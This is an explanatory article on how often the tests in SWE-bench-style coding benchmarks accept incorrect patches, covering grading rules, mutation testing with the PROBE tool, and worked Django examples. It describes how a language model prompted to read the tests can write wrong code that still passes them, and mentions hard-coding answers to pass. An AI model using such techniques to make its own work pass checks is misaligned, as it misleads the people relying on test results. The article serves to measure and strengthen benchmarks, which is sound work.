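# How often the tests in coding-agent benchmarks accept incorrect patches

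## How these benchmarks grade a patch, and what it means for a wrong one to pass

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a project's source code, editing files and running commands. Researchers and AI companies compare these agents mostly on benchmarks that share a design introduced in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The agent gets a real software project and a real complaint about it, and proposes a change to the code, called a patch. A script then applies the patch and runs a set of tests. If they all pass, the task counts as resolved. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves, and companies report this number when they release a model.

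These benchmarks grade a patch by running tests, and nobody reads the patch itself, so the score is only as reliable as the tests. A developer on the project wrote those tests to check one particular fix, often years before any agent tried the task. A patch can pass them and still be wrong. Published estimates of how often that happens range from a few percent to 77%, in good part because studies measure different things under similar names.

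### From a GitHub issue to a task

These benchmarks are built from records of ordinary work on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. A user opens an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and, if satisfied, merge into the code. Many pull requests also add tests, which are small programs that call the code and check the results.

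Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, among them the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test file, which left 11,407. Each of these yields four pieces:

- the text of the issue;
- the code as it stood just before the pull request;
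- the reference patch, meaning everything the pull request changed outside the test files;
- the test patch, meaning everything it changed inside them.

The agent sees the issue and the old code. Changes to a file go into the test patch if the file's path contains a word such as "test", and into the reference patch otherwise.

Next they applied each candidate's test patch to the old code and ran the tests, then added the reference patch and ran the same tests again. A test that fails in the first run and passes in the second is a fail-to-pass test, which demonstrates the bug and its repair. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks behavior that the fix should leave unchanged. They removed candidates that had no fail-to-pass tests or would not install, which left 2,294 tasks.

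The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. In 60% of the tasks, only one test directly checks the fix, and the others check behavior that already worked. One test can contain several checks, so counting tests slightly understates the evidence.

### The pass rule

Grading repeats the same procedure with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. The script restores the old code, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the test files that the pull request had changed (those and no others). The agent never sees these tests. The rule is short:

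*A patch passes if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes.*

A patch gets no partial credit, and a test with no result counts as a failure. Tests that failed even with the reference patch applied don't count toward the grade.

The rule establishes only that a patch passed the tests, but some sources treat passing as proof that the patch is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) states, "If the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, this means the edit solves the issue." *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for judging how well tests distinguish good patches from bad ones, sorts 82,579 agent patches into "correct" and "incorrect" pools according to whether they passed the official tests. Any wrong patch that passed those tests is therefore labeled "correct" in the new benchmark.

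### SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 tasks, mainly for vague issues and for tests that would reject valid fixes. It became the standard benchmark in model announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

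SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench that uses the same grading rule. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, and the rest are held back or come from private company code. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the public tasks span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The reference patches average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in SWE-bench. Tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits (saved states of the code), and human writers add a list of requirements and, where it matters, the names of the functions that the tests will call. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

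OpenAI at first recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified. Scores on Pro's public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken. The 30% includes tasks with overly strict tests, tasks with vague or misleading descriptions, and tasks whose tests cover too little of the requested feature. Only the last fault lets wrong patches pass, because an incomplete fix can satisfy the tests. Outsiders cannot easily work out how much of the 30% comes from each fault because OpenAI did not release its labels for the individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

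### Why a pull request's tests are weak graders

In ordinary development, these tests check a fix that the developer has already written and understands. They confirm that it works and detect if someone later undoes it by accident. Reviewers also read the code and can send it back, so the tests don't need to catch every incorrect fix that someone else might have written. A benchmark has no reviewers, and it uses the same few tests to judge every patch that any agent submits.

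*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between the purpose of the tests, which is to verify one specific patch, and the needs of a benchmark, which must tell correct patches from incorrect ones among all possible patches. The paper treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, though it isn't always necessary, since some tests reject good fixes. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers tend to test the symptom reported in the issue and leave the rest of the intended behavior unchecked. For example, an issue in the algebra library SymPy says that a function called `kernS` crashes on the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`, and the pull request added one line of test, which feeds `kernS` exactly that input. A patch that hard-coded the right answer for that string would pass the new line.

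An invented example makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a website shows its items in pages, and a function works out how many pages it needs:

```python
def page_count(n_items, per_page):
    return n_items // per_page
```

The operator `//` divides and throws away the remainder. A user reports that with 25 items and 10 to a page the site shows only two pages, and the last five items never appear. The developer's fix, our reference patch, rounds up:

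```python
    return (n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page
```

and the pull request adds one test:

```python
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3
```

An agent proposes something else:

```python
    return n_items // per_page + 1
```

| Items, at 10 per page | Old code | Reference patch | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's patch passes the test, but it also adds an empty page whenever the items fill their pages exactly, which the old code handled correctly. A pass-to-pass test with 20 items would have caught this. If the project's existing tests check only that a page size of zero raises an error, however, they also pass, and the task counts as resolved.

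In a similar real case, a Django task that Yu and colleagues examined, the reference patch converts a database password to text before sending it to another program, which accepts only text. The pull request's test uses only passwords that are already text, so 25 agent patches passed without the conversion.

### Passing, matching, correct, mergeable

Yu and colleagues count those 25 patches as wrong, and a password stored as a number would make them fail. But the issue asked for a change in how Django launches the other program, and someone who had read only the issue might say that the patches did what it asked. To settle such cases, we need to distinguish four properties of a patch that people easily confuse.

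A patch *passes* if it meets the rule above, which a computer can check in minutes by running a finite list of tests.

A patch *behaves like the reference patch* if the two give the same result on every input. This is a much stronger condition than passing the tests, because a patch can pass any number of tests and still give a different result on some other input, and one such input is enough to show that the condition fails.

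A patch *satisfies the issue* if it does what the issue asks, and the reference patch may not be the only way to do that. Suppose a version of `page_count` rounds up correctly but raises an error when the number of items is negative, while the reference patch returns 0. That difference doesn't matter to the user with the missing items. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) generated tests that showed 29.6% of passing patches behaving differently from the reference patch. When they examined a sample of these divergent patches by hand, they judged only 28.6% of the sample certainly incorrect. A difference from the reference patch is therefore a reason to look closer, but doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Benchmarks still use the reference patch as their standard because they have no better one. If the developer's fix was incomplete, a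 patch could match it perfectly and still not satisfy the issue.

Finally, a patch *would be merged* if the maintainers would accept it into the project. They also consider style, duplication and how hard the code will be to maintain, so they may request changes to a patch that fully fixes the bug. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would not have merged roughly half of the passing ones. The same maintainers, who did not know where each patch came from, accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which had been merged. The share of passing patches that maintainers reject is therefore a poor estimate of the share that are wrong. Some newer benchmarks directly grade whether a patch would be merged. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores solutions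 against criteria from open-source maintainers and gives zero to any solution that fails a blocking criterion.

When counting the benchmark's mistakes, we treat a patch as correct if it satisfies the issue and does not break what worked before. A *false acceptance* is an incorrect patch that passes the tests, such as the agent's version of `page_count`, and a *false rejection* is a correct patch that fails them. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`. That name is not in the issue, so a correct fix that gives its helper another name fails at the import. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks by looking for import errors when the tests ran on the old code, but the filter missed this one. The people who built Verified and Pro put most of their effort into false rejections. Pro's lists of function names are meant to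 prevent them, but they do not stop a wrong patch that uses the right names.

### Four numbers that go by the name of a rate

Suppose someone publishes the claim that a benchmark's tests "accept wrong patches 20% of the time". Twenty percent of what? The literature has at least four answers. Two of them involve no agent at all. Researchers take the reference patch and deliberately change it so that it should behave differently; such a copy is a program variant. A variant that still passes the whole test suite is a surviving variant, and it points to something that the tests do not check. From variants one can compute:

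- the *share of tasks with at least one surviving variant*;
- the *share of variants that survive*.

From patches that agents really submitted one can compute:

- the *share of passing patches that are incorrect*;
- the *inflation of the resolve rate*, meaning the percentage points by which it exceeds the share of tasks the agent solved correctly.

A hypothetical benchmark has ten tasks. A researcher has added 20 variants to each task, 200 in all, and we assume that all of them are wrong. One agent has submitted one patch per task.

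| Task | Surviving variants, of 20 | Agent's patch | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | passes | correct |
| B | 0 | fails | incorrect |
| C | 0 | passes | correct |
| D | 1 | passes | correct |
| E | 1 | fails | incorrect |
| F | 1 | fails | incorrect |
| G | 2 | passes | incorrect |
| H | 2 | fails | incorrect |
| I | 3 | fails | incorrect |
| J | 4 | fails | incorrect |

Seven of the ten tasks, or 70%, have a surviving variant. Fourteen of the 200 variants, or 7%, survive. One of the agent's four passing patches, or 25%, is incorrect (the one on task G). The agent's resolve rate is 40%, but it solved 30% of the tasks correctly, so the resolve rate is inflated by 10 points. These four figures (70%, 7%, 25% and 10 points) all describe the same tests, and the largest is ten times the smallest.

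The 70% figure is much higher than the 7% figure mostly because a task counts toward the 70% if even one variant passes, and each additional variant is another chance. If each variant survived independently with probability *s*, the expected share of tasks with at least one survivor among *k* variants would be 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With *s* at 7%, that gives 7% of tasks for one variant each, 30% for five and 77% for twenty. In the table, the survivors cluster in a few tasks, which brings the share down to 70%. A share of tasks therefore means little without knowing how many variants the researchers tried.

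The two figures from agents' patches have a simpler relation, as long as the tests reject no correct patches:

*inflation = resolve rate × share of passing patches that are incorrect*

which here is 40% × 25% = 10 points. An agent that passes few tasks can have a dreadful share of incorrect patches and hardly any inflation.

Published figures exist for all four measures. Li and colleagues report that 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%, have at least one surviving variant. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports the share of variants that survive as 271 of 1,307, or 20.7%, though for first drafts of newly written tests rather than tests from pull requests. Yu and colleagues report both measures that require agents. They strengthened the tests in Verified and re-ran the passing patches of 30 leading agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of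 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts on the 500 tasks, so the rejected patches are 14.56% of all attempts, which exactly matches the average fall in resolve rate they report, in percentage points. Quoted figures of 20% and 15 points may therefore well describe the same 2,184 patches.

Variants and an agent's patch can also give different results for the same task. In the table, task J has the weakest tests, but they didn't affect the agent's score because its patch was bad enough to fail anyway. The tests for task D can accept a wrong patch, but the agent's patch there is correct. False rejections also complicate the inflation figure. If the agent's rejected patch on task B had been correct, the agent would have solved four tasks out of ten, and its resolve rate of 40% would be accurate even though a quarter of its passing patches were wrong.

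## Planting wrong variants of the reference fix

The share of tasks with a surviving variant and the share of variants that survive both come from mutation testing, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s to judge how good a set of tests is. Researchers can use it to examine a benchmark's tests before anyone has submitted a patch.

### Mutation testing

When every test passes, either the program is right or the tests check too little. To find out which, a programmer can put one small fault into each of many copies of the program, run the tests on every copy and count the copies that pass every test. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. Researchers usually cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the founding publication.

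In this literature a faulty copy is a mutant (our program variant), and a rule for making one, such as "replace `and` with `or`", is a mutation operator. A test kills a variant if it gives a different result on the variant than on the original program. The grade for the tests is the mutation score:

*mutation score = variants killed ÷ variants that are not equivalent to the original*

The reference patch in the earlier `page_count` example returns `(n_items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, and its one new test uses 25 items at 10 to a page. The table shows what five variants return.

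| Change to the reference patch | 25 items | 21 items | 20 items | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 2 | passes |
| the `+` becomes `-` | 1 | 1 | 0 | killed |
| `//` becomes `/` | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | killed |
| `1` becomes `0` | 3 | 3 | 3 | survives |
| `1` becomes `2` | 3 | 2 | 2 | survives |
| rewritten as `(n_items - 1) // per_page + 1` | 3 | 3 | 2 | survives |

Four of the five variants behave differently from the reference patch, and the test kills two of those four, so the mutation score is 50%. The variant with `0` computes the same result as the agent's wrong patch for this function, `n_items // per_page + 1`. Someone who had never seen the agent's patch could therefore have found the gap in the test that let it through. A test with 20 items would kill the variant with `0`, but the variant with `2` gives the right answer for 20 and fails only when one item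 is left over, as with 21.

The last row is an equivalent variant, which gives the same answer as the reference patch for every input, so no test can kill it. Such variants are an old weakness of the method. Jia and Harman explain that no program can detect all of them, because program equivalence is undecidable in general, and that someone usually has to examine the surviving variants by hand.

A test detects a wrong variant only if it runs the changed code, uses values for which the change matters, and checks a result that shows the difference. The test with 25 items runs the changed line in every row of the table, but two of the faults have no effect when the value is 25.

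A program can be wrong in endless ways, and mutation testing tries only a few tiny ones. Two assumptions justify this. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write code that is close to correct. The coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues proposed, is that tests able to catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch most of the complicated ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, put the argument formally. Let *f* be the function that a program *P* is meant to compute, Φ the set of programs close to *P*, and *D* a finite set of test inputs. Then *P* passes the mutant test if

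- *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*, and
- every program *Q* in Φ either computes the same function as *P* or gives *Q*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*) for some *x* in *D*.

If a competent programmer wrote *P*, then *P* or one of its neighbors in Φ is correct. Any neighbor that behaves differently from *P* gives a different output on some input in *D*, and it is wrong there because *P* is right on every input in *D*. A correct neighbor must therefore behave the same as *P*, so *P* is correct in either case.

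Nobody can try every program in Φ, so testers try a small subset, each with one change, and rely on the coupling effect for the rest. Jia and Harman describe some evidence for this effect. In Jefferson Offutt's experiments on small programs, tests that killed the variants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three.

In a benchmark, the reference patch is assumed to be correct, and researchers want to know whether the tests reject incorrect ones. The competent programmer hypothesis then becomes the assumption that agents write patches close to the reference. Variants of the reference patch are good stand-ins for agents' mistakes only if that assumption holds. If an agent misreads the issue and rewrites some other file, its patch is nothing like the reference, and even a perfect mutation score is little guarantee that the tests would reject it.

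### How PROBE makes its variants

Li and colleagues used a tool called PROBE to apply mutation testing to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their paper appeared at ASE 2026, a software-engineering conference. In the first version, from April 2026, the paper was titled *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* and the tool was called STING. PROBE also writes new tests to reject the wrong variants that pass the existing ones, but those variants alone show where a test suite is weak.

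PROBE changes code only inside what the paper calls the patch region. If the developer's fix changed lines inside a function, the region is that whole function, so that PROBE can also alter the branches and return statements around the fix. A fix that touches several functions has several regions. For changed lines outside any function, such as a setting at the top of a file, the region is just those lines.

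PROBE makes variants in two ways. The older way uses 32 fixed operators, which Li and colleagues adapted from three mutation-testing tools for Python (Mutmut, MutPy and Cosmic Ray). One operator replaces a condition with `False`, another changes `>` to `>=`, and a third reverses the order of a loop. For each task, PROBE tries each operator ten times, each time changing one randomly chosen place where the operator could apply. If a function contains no loop, the loop operators produce nothing. Li and colleagues chose ten attempts because further attempts produced few new surviving variants in preliminary trials.

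The newer way is to ask a language model for the wrong variants. For each task, PROBE sends the same request ten times to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, and asks again if an answer duplicates an earlier one. The model gets the issue, the reference patch and the tests. Its instructions are to make a local change near the reference patch that alters the patch's behavior, looks like a developer's plausible but slightly wrong attempt, and is still likely to pass the tests. It must avoid obvious cheats, such as a function that returns a fixed value whatever its input, and keep the names and parameters that other code relies on.

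Unlike a fixed operator, a language model can change a condition and the matching return value together, so that the code still makes sense. It can also read the tests, work out which behavior they check and make its change elsewhere, whereas fixed operators choose where to make changes without regard to what the tests check.

Some of the resulting variants will be equivalent to the reference patch, so PROBE filters them in three steps:

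1. It discards duplicates and variants that differ only in comments, formatting, documentation or log messages. To do so, it compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code without its layout.
2. It asks a language model whether each remaining variant is an equivalent rewrite, and drops those the model judges equivalent. The prompt comes from earlier work in which language models were good at this task.
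3. It keeps only variants that change the same files as the reference patch, add no separate block of changes, and do more than rename things, reword messages or move code around.

If applied strictly, the last step rules out some changes that the patch region allows. An operator may change any line of the enclosing function, but a change far from the developer's edit would appear as a separate block, and PROBE would discard the variant.

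PROBE then runs the task's whole test suite on each variant, ignoring runs that time out or fail because of the test environment. Li and colleagues define a surviving variant as one that passes all the tests *and* violates the intended behavior of the reference patch. The test run establishes only the first condition. PROBE relies on its earlier filters for the second, so some survivors may be harmless.

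### How many variants survived

| | Fixed operators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one surviving variant | 50 (10.0%) | 380 (76.0%) |
| Surviving variants | 209 | 1,915 |
| Surviving variants per affected task | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The fixed operators added only five tasks to the language model's 380, which gives the total of 385, or 77%.

With 32 operators and ten attempts each, PROBE could make up to 320 attempts per task, while the language model wrote only ten variants. The model still found survivors in more than seven times as many tasks, at least partly because it could read the tests and was instructed to get past them. The 77% therefore measures how often a model that can read the tests can find a gap in them. The chance that an ordinary wrong patch passes is a different quantity, because the agents that the benchmark grades never see the tests.

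The figure also depends on which model writes the variants. GPT-5-mini wrote all the language-model variants, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might expose different gaps in the tests. Much stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and one of them would probably produce wrong variants that pass the tests in some of the 115 tasks where PROBE found none. The tests for those tasks may also accept wrong patches that look nothing like the reference patch.

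At least 38% of the language model's variants that were run against the tests survived. The model generated ten variants for each of 500 tasks, and 1,915 of those 5,000 survived, which is 38%. Filters removed some of the 5,000 before the tests ran, so the share among tested variants must be higher. If each variant survived independently with a probability of 38%, 99% of tasks would have at least one survivor. Only 76% do, so the survivors are concentrated. About half of the model's variants survived in 380 tasks, and none did in the other 120. This suggests that some test suites are much stronger than others, and that a typical suite that accepts one of these variants accepts several.

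At least one variant from the language model survived in 380 tasks, compared with 50 for the fixed operators. In 335 tasks, a variant from the language model survived but no single-change variant from the fixed operators did. According to the coupling effect, tests that catch simple faults should also catch most complicated ones. These results don't fairly refute that, because the coupling effect concerns complicated faults in general, and the model had selected these faults for their chance of passing. The operators also sampled places at random and lost some variants to the filters, so the tests in those 335 tasks may not catch every simple fault either. Still, fixed operators alone would have made SWE-bench Verified look much better tested than it is, with nine in ten tasks apparently free of gaps.

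### Which changes the tests missed

Li and colleagues sorted the operators into seven categories. The operators in one of them, data access, left no survivors at all.

| Category | Operators | Example | Surviving variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions and Boolean logic | 7 | a condition becomes `False` | 109 (52.2%) |
| Numbers and other values | 6 | `len(x)` becomes `0` | 67 (32.1%) |
| Loops | 5 | the loop runs in reverse order | 14 (6.7%) |
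| Exceptions | 2 | the code raises a different type of error | 9 (4.3%) |
| Return values and defaults | 2 | `return x` becomes `return None` | 7 (3.3%) |
| Structure | 5 | a decorator (a wrapper around a function) disappears | 3 (1.4%) |
| Data access and slicing | 5 | a slice starts at a different position | 0 |

The operator that replaces a condition with `False` accounts for 55 of the 209. When such a variant survives, the tests pass even though the code inside that `if` never runs. The developer may have written that code for a case the issue describes, but no test depends on it. The operator that replaces a condition with `True` left 16 survivors.

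The language model's variants don't follow fixed rules, so Li and colleagues classified them by the kind of statement that changed. Conditions were again the most common, with 1,040 of 1,915 variants (54.3%). Changes to a whole function or class made up 16.9%, assignments 11.9% and return statements 6.9%. The remaining 10% were changes to calls, loops, exception handling and a few others. Fixed operators make one change at a time, so they rarely produce anything like a change to a whole function, which usually spans several statements.

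Changed conditions make up more than half of the survivors in both groups, from which Li and colleagues conclude that test suites often fail to pin down how branches behave. That is plausible, and the 55 conditions that became `False` are good evidence for it. But the percentages are shares of the survivors, so they don't show how many variants of each kind the tests killed. If most of the variants changed a condition, most of the survivors would too, even if the tests caught wrong conditions as reliably as other errors. There is particular reason to expect this with the language model, because its prompt lists "condition changes" first among the possible directions for a change, followed by boundary adjustments, which also usually involve editing a comparison.

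### Four kinds of gap in the tests

The type of change reveals little about what was missing from the tests. To identify the gaps, Li and colleagues drew a random 20% of the affected tasks (77 of 385) and compared the surviving variants with the reference patch and the tests. The first author derived categories from the cases, and the second author then independently assigned each task to one. They disagreed on three of the 77 tasks and settled those by discussion. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.94.

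| Gap | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | 55.8% |
| Untested paths | 15 | 19.5% |
| Weak assertions | 13 | 16.9% |
| Missing environment | 6 | 7.8% |

Some tests try only one or two representative inputs and leave out boundary values or other settings. In the task django-11239, the fix makes Django pass all the user's SSL parameters, which control encryption of the database connection, to another program it launches. The test tries only one configuration, with `sslmode` set to `verify-ca`, so a patch could mishandle the other settings and still pass. The test for `page_count` has the same fault.

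**Untested paths.** The fix changes two or more paths through the code, and the tests cover only the main one. The fix in django-11095 adds a method, `get_inlines()`, that developers can override to choose which extra forms appear on an administration page. The test covers a custom version, but no test checks the default, which most projects would presumably use.

**Weak assertions.** An assertion is the line of a test that compares a result with the expected one. Here the test runs the right code with a suitable input, and the wrong result is there to see, but the assertion looks at too little of it. The fix in django-9296 lets a program loop over a `Paginator`, Django's class for splitting a list of items into pages. Each step of the loop should give a `Page` object, which holds the items and also knows things such as its own page number. The test converts what it gets into a plain list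 and compares the contents:

```python
assert list(page) == [1, 2]
```

This simplified line holds for a `Page` with the items 1 and 2, and also for the bare list `[1, 2]`. Three surviving variants returned the raw items instead of a `Page`. Code elsewhere that read the page number from the result would crash.

**Missing environment.** The tests run in a clean setup, and the fault appears only in a less tidy one. In django-10973, Django passes the database password to the PostgreSQL command-line program through the `PGPASSWORD` environment variable. The test starts with `PGPASSWORD` unset and replaces the program with a stand-in that always succeeds. One wrong variant that passes the test goes wrong if `PGPASSWORD` already has a value, and doesn't check for errors from the program. This kind of gap is the rarest, but Li and colleagues consider it particularly risky because a patch could pass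 automated testing and then fail silently on a real server.

To kill a variant, a test must run the changed code, use inputs for which the change makes a difference, and check that difference. The categories correspond fairly well to failures at these three steps. An untested path is a failure at the first step, too few inputs at the second, and a weak assertion at the third. A missing environment also belongs to the second if we count the state of the machine as an input. A developer could fix a weak assertion with a better comparison, but the other categories, which cover about five in six of the sampled tasks, need a new scenario.

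The sample is small, so the shares are approximate; the 55.8%, for instance, has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The high kappa shows that two people can apply the categories consistently once someone has defined them, but it doesn't measure whether the variants are really wrong. Too few inputs and untested paths can also be hard to tell apart, since a test usually reaches a new path through a new input. The task that Li and colleagues use as their main example shows this overlap.

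### A worked example: django-11276

Some characters have a special meaning in HTML, the language of web pages, so a program has to replace them with codes to show them as ordinary text. This is called escaping, and Django does it with a function named `escape()`. In April 2019, Dufresne suggested in *Use Python stdlib html.escape() to in django.utils.html.escape()* that Django replace its own version with the one that comes with Python, which does nearly the same thing and was faster in his measurements (2.45 microseconds per call instead of 4.03). His one small concern was that Django turned an apostrophe into `&#39;`, while Python turns it into `&#x27;`. Browsers show both as an apostrophe, so the change looked harmless.

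However, another Django function depended on the old code. `urlize()` finds web addresses in a text and turns them into links. The text may already be escaped, so `urlize()` first has to convert any codes in an address back into characters. It did this with a small helper that knew `&#39;` and had never heard of `&#x27;`. Simplified to two characters and a single link, the old code worked like this:

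```python
def escape(text):
    return text.replace("&", "&amp;").replace("'", "&#39;")

def unescape(text):
    return text.replace("&amp;", "&").replace("&#39;", "'")

def urlize(link):
    address = unescape(link)
    return f'<a href="{escape(address)}">{link}</a>'
```

The part after `href=` is where the link leads, and the part before `</a>` is what the reader sees. Dufresne's fix, which the Linux distribution openSUSE carries as *File unescape.patch of Package python-Django.18994* (Dufresne, 2019), changed both functions and removed the helper. In the simplified version:

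```python
def escape(text):
    return html.escape(text)         # ' becomes &#x27;

def urlize(link):
    address = html.unescape(link)    # reverses both codes
    return f'<a href="{escape(address)}">{link}</a>'
```

Li and colleagues report that PROBE altered the logic of `urlize()` in this reference patch and that the variant passed every original test. They don't print the variant, but one change that must have this effect is to keep the new `escape()` and put the old helper back:

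```python
def urlize(link):
    address = unescape(link)         # reverses &#39; but not &#x27;
    return f'<a href="{escape(address)}">{link}</a>'
```

We know this passes because Trae, a coding agent from ByteDance, submitted the same thing. It updated `escape()` but left `urlize()` unchanged, and the benchmark counted the task as resolved.

Escaping the address `http://example.com/it's` and passing the result to `urlize()` shows what goes wrong. The table tracks what happens to the last part of the address.

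| Step | Old code | Reference patch | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `escape()` returns | `it&#39;s` | `it&#x27;s` | `it&#x27;s` |
| `urlize()` converts this back to | `it's` | `it's` | `it&#x27;s` |
| `urlize()` escapes it again for the link | `it&#39;s` | `it&#x27;s` | `it&amp;#x27;s` |
| The browser asks the site for | `/it's` | `/it's` | `/it&` |

With Trae's patch, the helper doesn't recognize the new code and leaves it in the address. The second escaping then replaces the `&` in that code with another code. The browser undoes only the second escaping, which leaves `it&#x27;s`. In a web address, `#` introduces a position within a page, so the browser requests the page `/it&` and ignores the rest. The link text still looks right, but the link goes to the wrong page.

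The pull request for this fix changed 14 test files, mostly by replacing `&#39;` with `&#x27;` in the expected output. Li and colleagues write that no test exercises the part of `urlize()` that processes addresses, and their simplified version of the example has one test, which calls only `escape()`. The real tests come closer to the bug. Three of the checks that Dufresne changed call `urlize()` with an apostrophe in the text, and one of them, which passes in `www.server.com'abc`, does run the address-processing code. But in Django's source code, `urlize()` splits a text at every plain apostrophe before it looks for addresses, so the link in this check ends at `.com` and the apostrophe lands outside it. In another check the apostrophes surround the link, and the third contains no link. An apostrophe can get inside a link only if an earlier step has already escaped it, and none of the three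 checks covers that case.

This task belongs under "too few inputs" because the real test files run the path but leave out the one kind of address that matters. Based on the simplified version alone, we would put it under "untested paths".

Trae's patch counts as a false acceptance because a link that worked before the patch now leads to the wrong page. The patch does what the ticket literally asks, since Dufresne's text mentions only `escape()`. Few users would notice the fault, because it appears only when a web address contains an apostrophe and an earlier step has already escaped the text. A developer who searched Django's code for `&#39;` before changing `escape()` would have found the helper at once, in the same file. PROBE later added a test that sends text through both functions and checks the final address, and Trae's patch fails it.

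## What a surviving variant proves

In django-11276, PROBE followed up its surviving variant with a test that the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. It produced no such test for 174 of the 385 tasks with a survivor, so the survivors are the only evidence against those test suites. Passing the tests doesn't establish that a variant behaves differently from the reference patch for some input, or that the fix requires the reference patch's behavior for that input. Both must be true for a survivor to show that the tests accept incorrect fixes.

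### Why no program can decide equivalence

Equivalent variants always survive, and no program can pick out all of them. To see why, suppose that some checker could decide, for any two functions, whether they are equivalent. Take any program `Q` and write two functions:

```python
def original(n):
    return 0

def variant(n):
    if finishes_within(Q, n):    # run Q for n steps
        return 1
    return 0
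```

Both functions always return an answer. If `Q` stops after 5,000 steps, `variant(5000)` returns 1 and the functions differ. If `Q` runs forever, the variant returns 0 for every `n` and is equivalent to the original. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every pair, and many individual pairs are easy to check. In astropy-14365, the reference patch makes a file reader accept `NO`, which marks missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. Yu and colleagues show a variant that accepts only `NO` and `no`. It survives because the tests contain only those two spellings, but it fails on the input `No`.

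A model meant to write incorrect variants can also produce equivalent ones. For matplotlib-20826, a model's explanation described how its change broke the distinction between major and minor grid lines, but the code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. PROBE would discard that variant because it compares syntax trees, but it has no equally simple check for a condition rewritten in different but equivalent terms.

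Shu, Tian and colleagues cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of all variants are equivalent (*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, 2026). The share is higher among survivors, because tests can kill only variants that behave differently from the original. It also rises as the tests improve, which makes each survivor weaker evidence of a gap in the tests. Suppose 10 of 100 variants are equivalent. If the tests kill 60 of the other 90, 40 survive and a quarter of those are equivalent. If better tests kill 80 of the 90, 20 survive and half of those are equivalent.

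### How well language models judge equivalence

SWE-ABS, the test-strengthening system from Yu and colleagues' paper of the same name, and PROBE both use language models to identify equivalent variants. If a model mistakes an equivalent variant for a wrong one, that harmless variant counts as a survivor and the tests look weaker than they are. The opposite mistake hides a real gap in the tests.

Li and colleagues took their prompt from *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Tian and colleagues, 2024). The best method in that study trained a model further on labeled pairs, whereas PROBE only sends a prompt. The follow-up by Shu and colleagues shows how much this difference matters, using a Java test set of 1,650 pairs of an original and a variant, 249 of them equivalent. They publish averages over the two classes, and the counts below are the ones that reproduce those averages.

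| Screen | Equivalent variants it caught, of 249 | Different variants it wrongly called equivalent, of 1,401 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompt only | 23 (9%) | 24 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B), prompt only | 88 (35%) | 187 (13%) |
| UniXCoder, trained on labeled pairs | 160 (64%) | 9 (1%) |

GPT-4 judged 1,400 of the 1,650 pairs correctly, or 85%. Someone who answered "different" every time would have got 1,401 right.

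These results don't transfer directly to PROBE. It uses GPT-5-mini, which is two years newer than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and may well judge equivalence far better. The variants in the Java set also came from fixed operators, and the models saw one method at a time. But Li and colleagues report no comparison of their screen with human labels, so its error rate is unknown.

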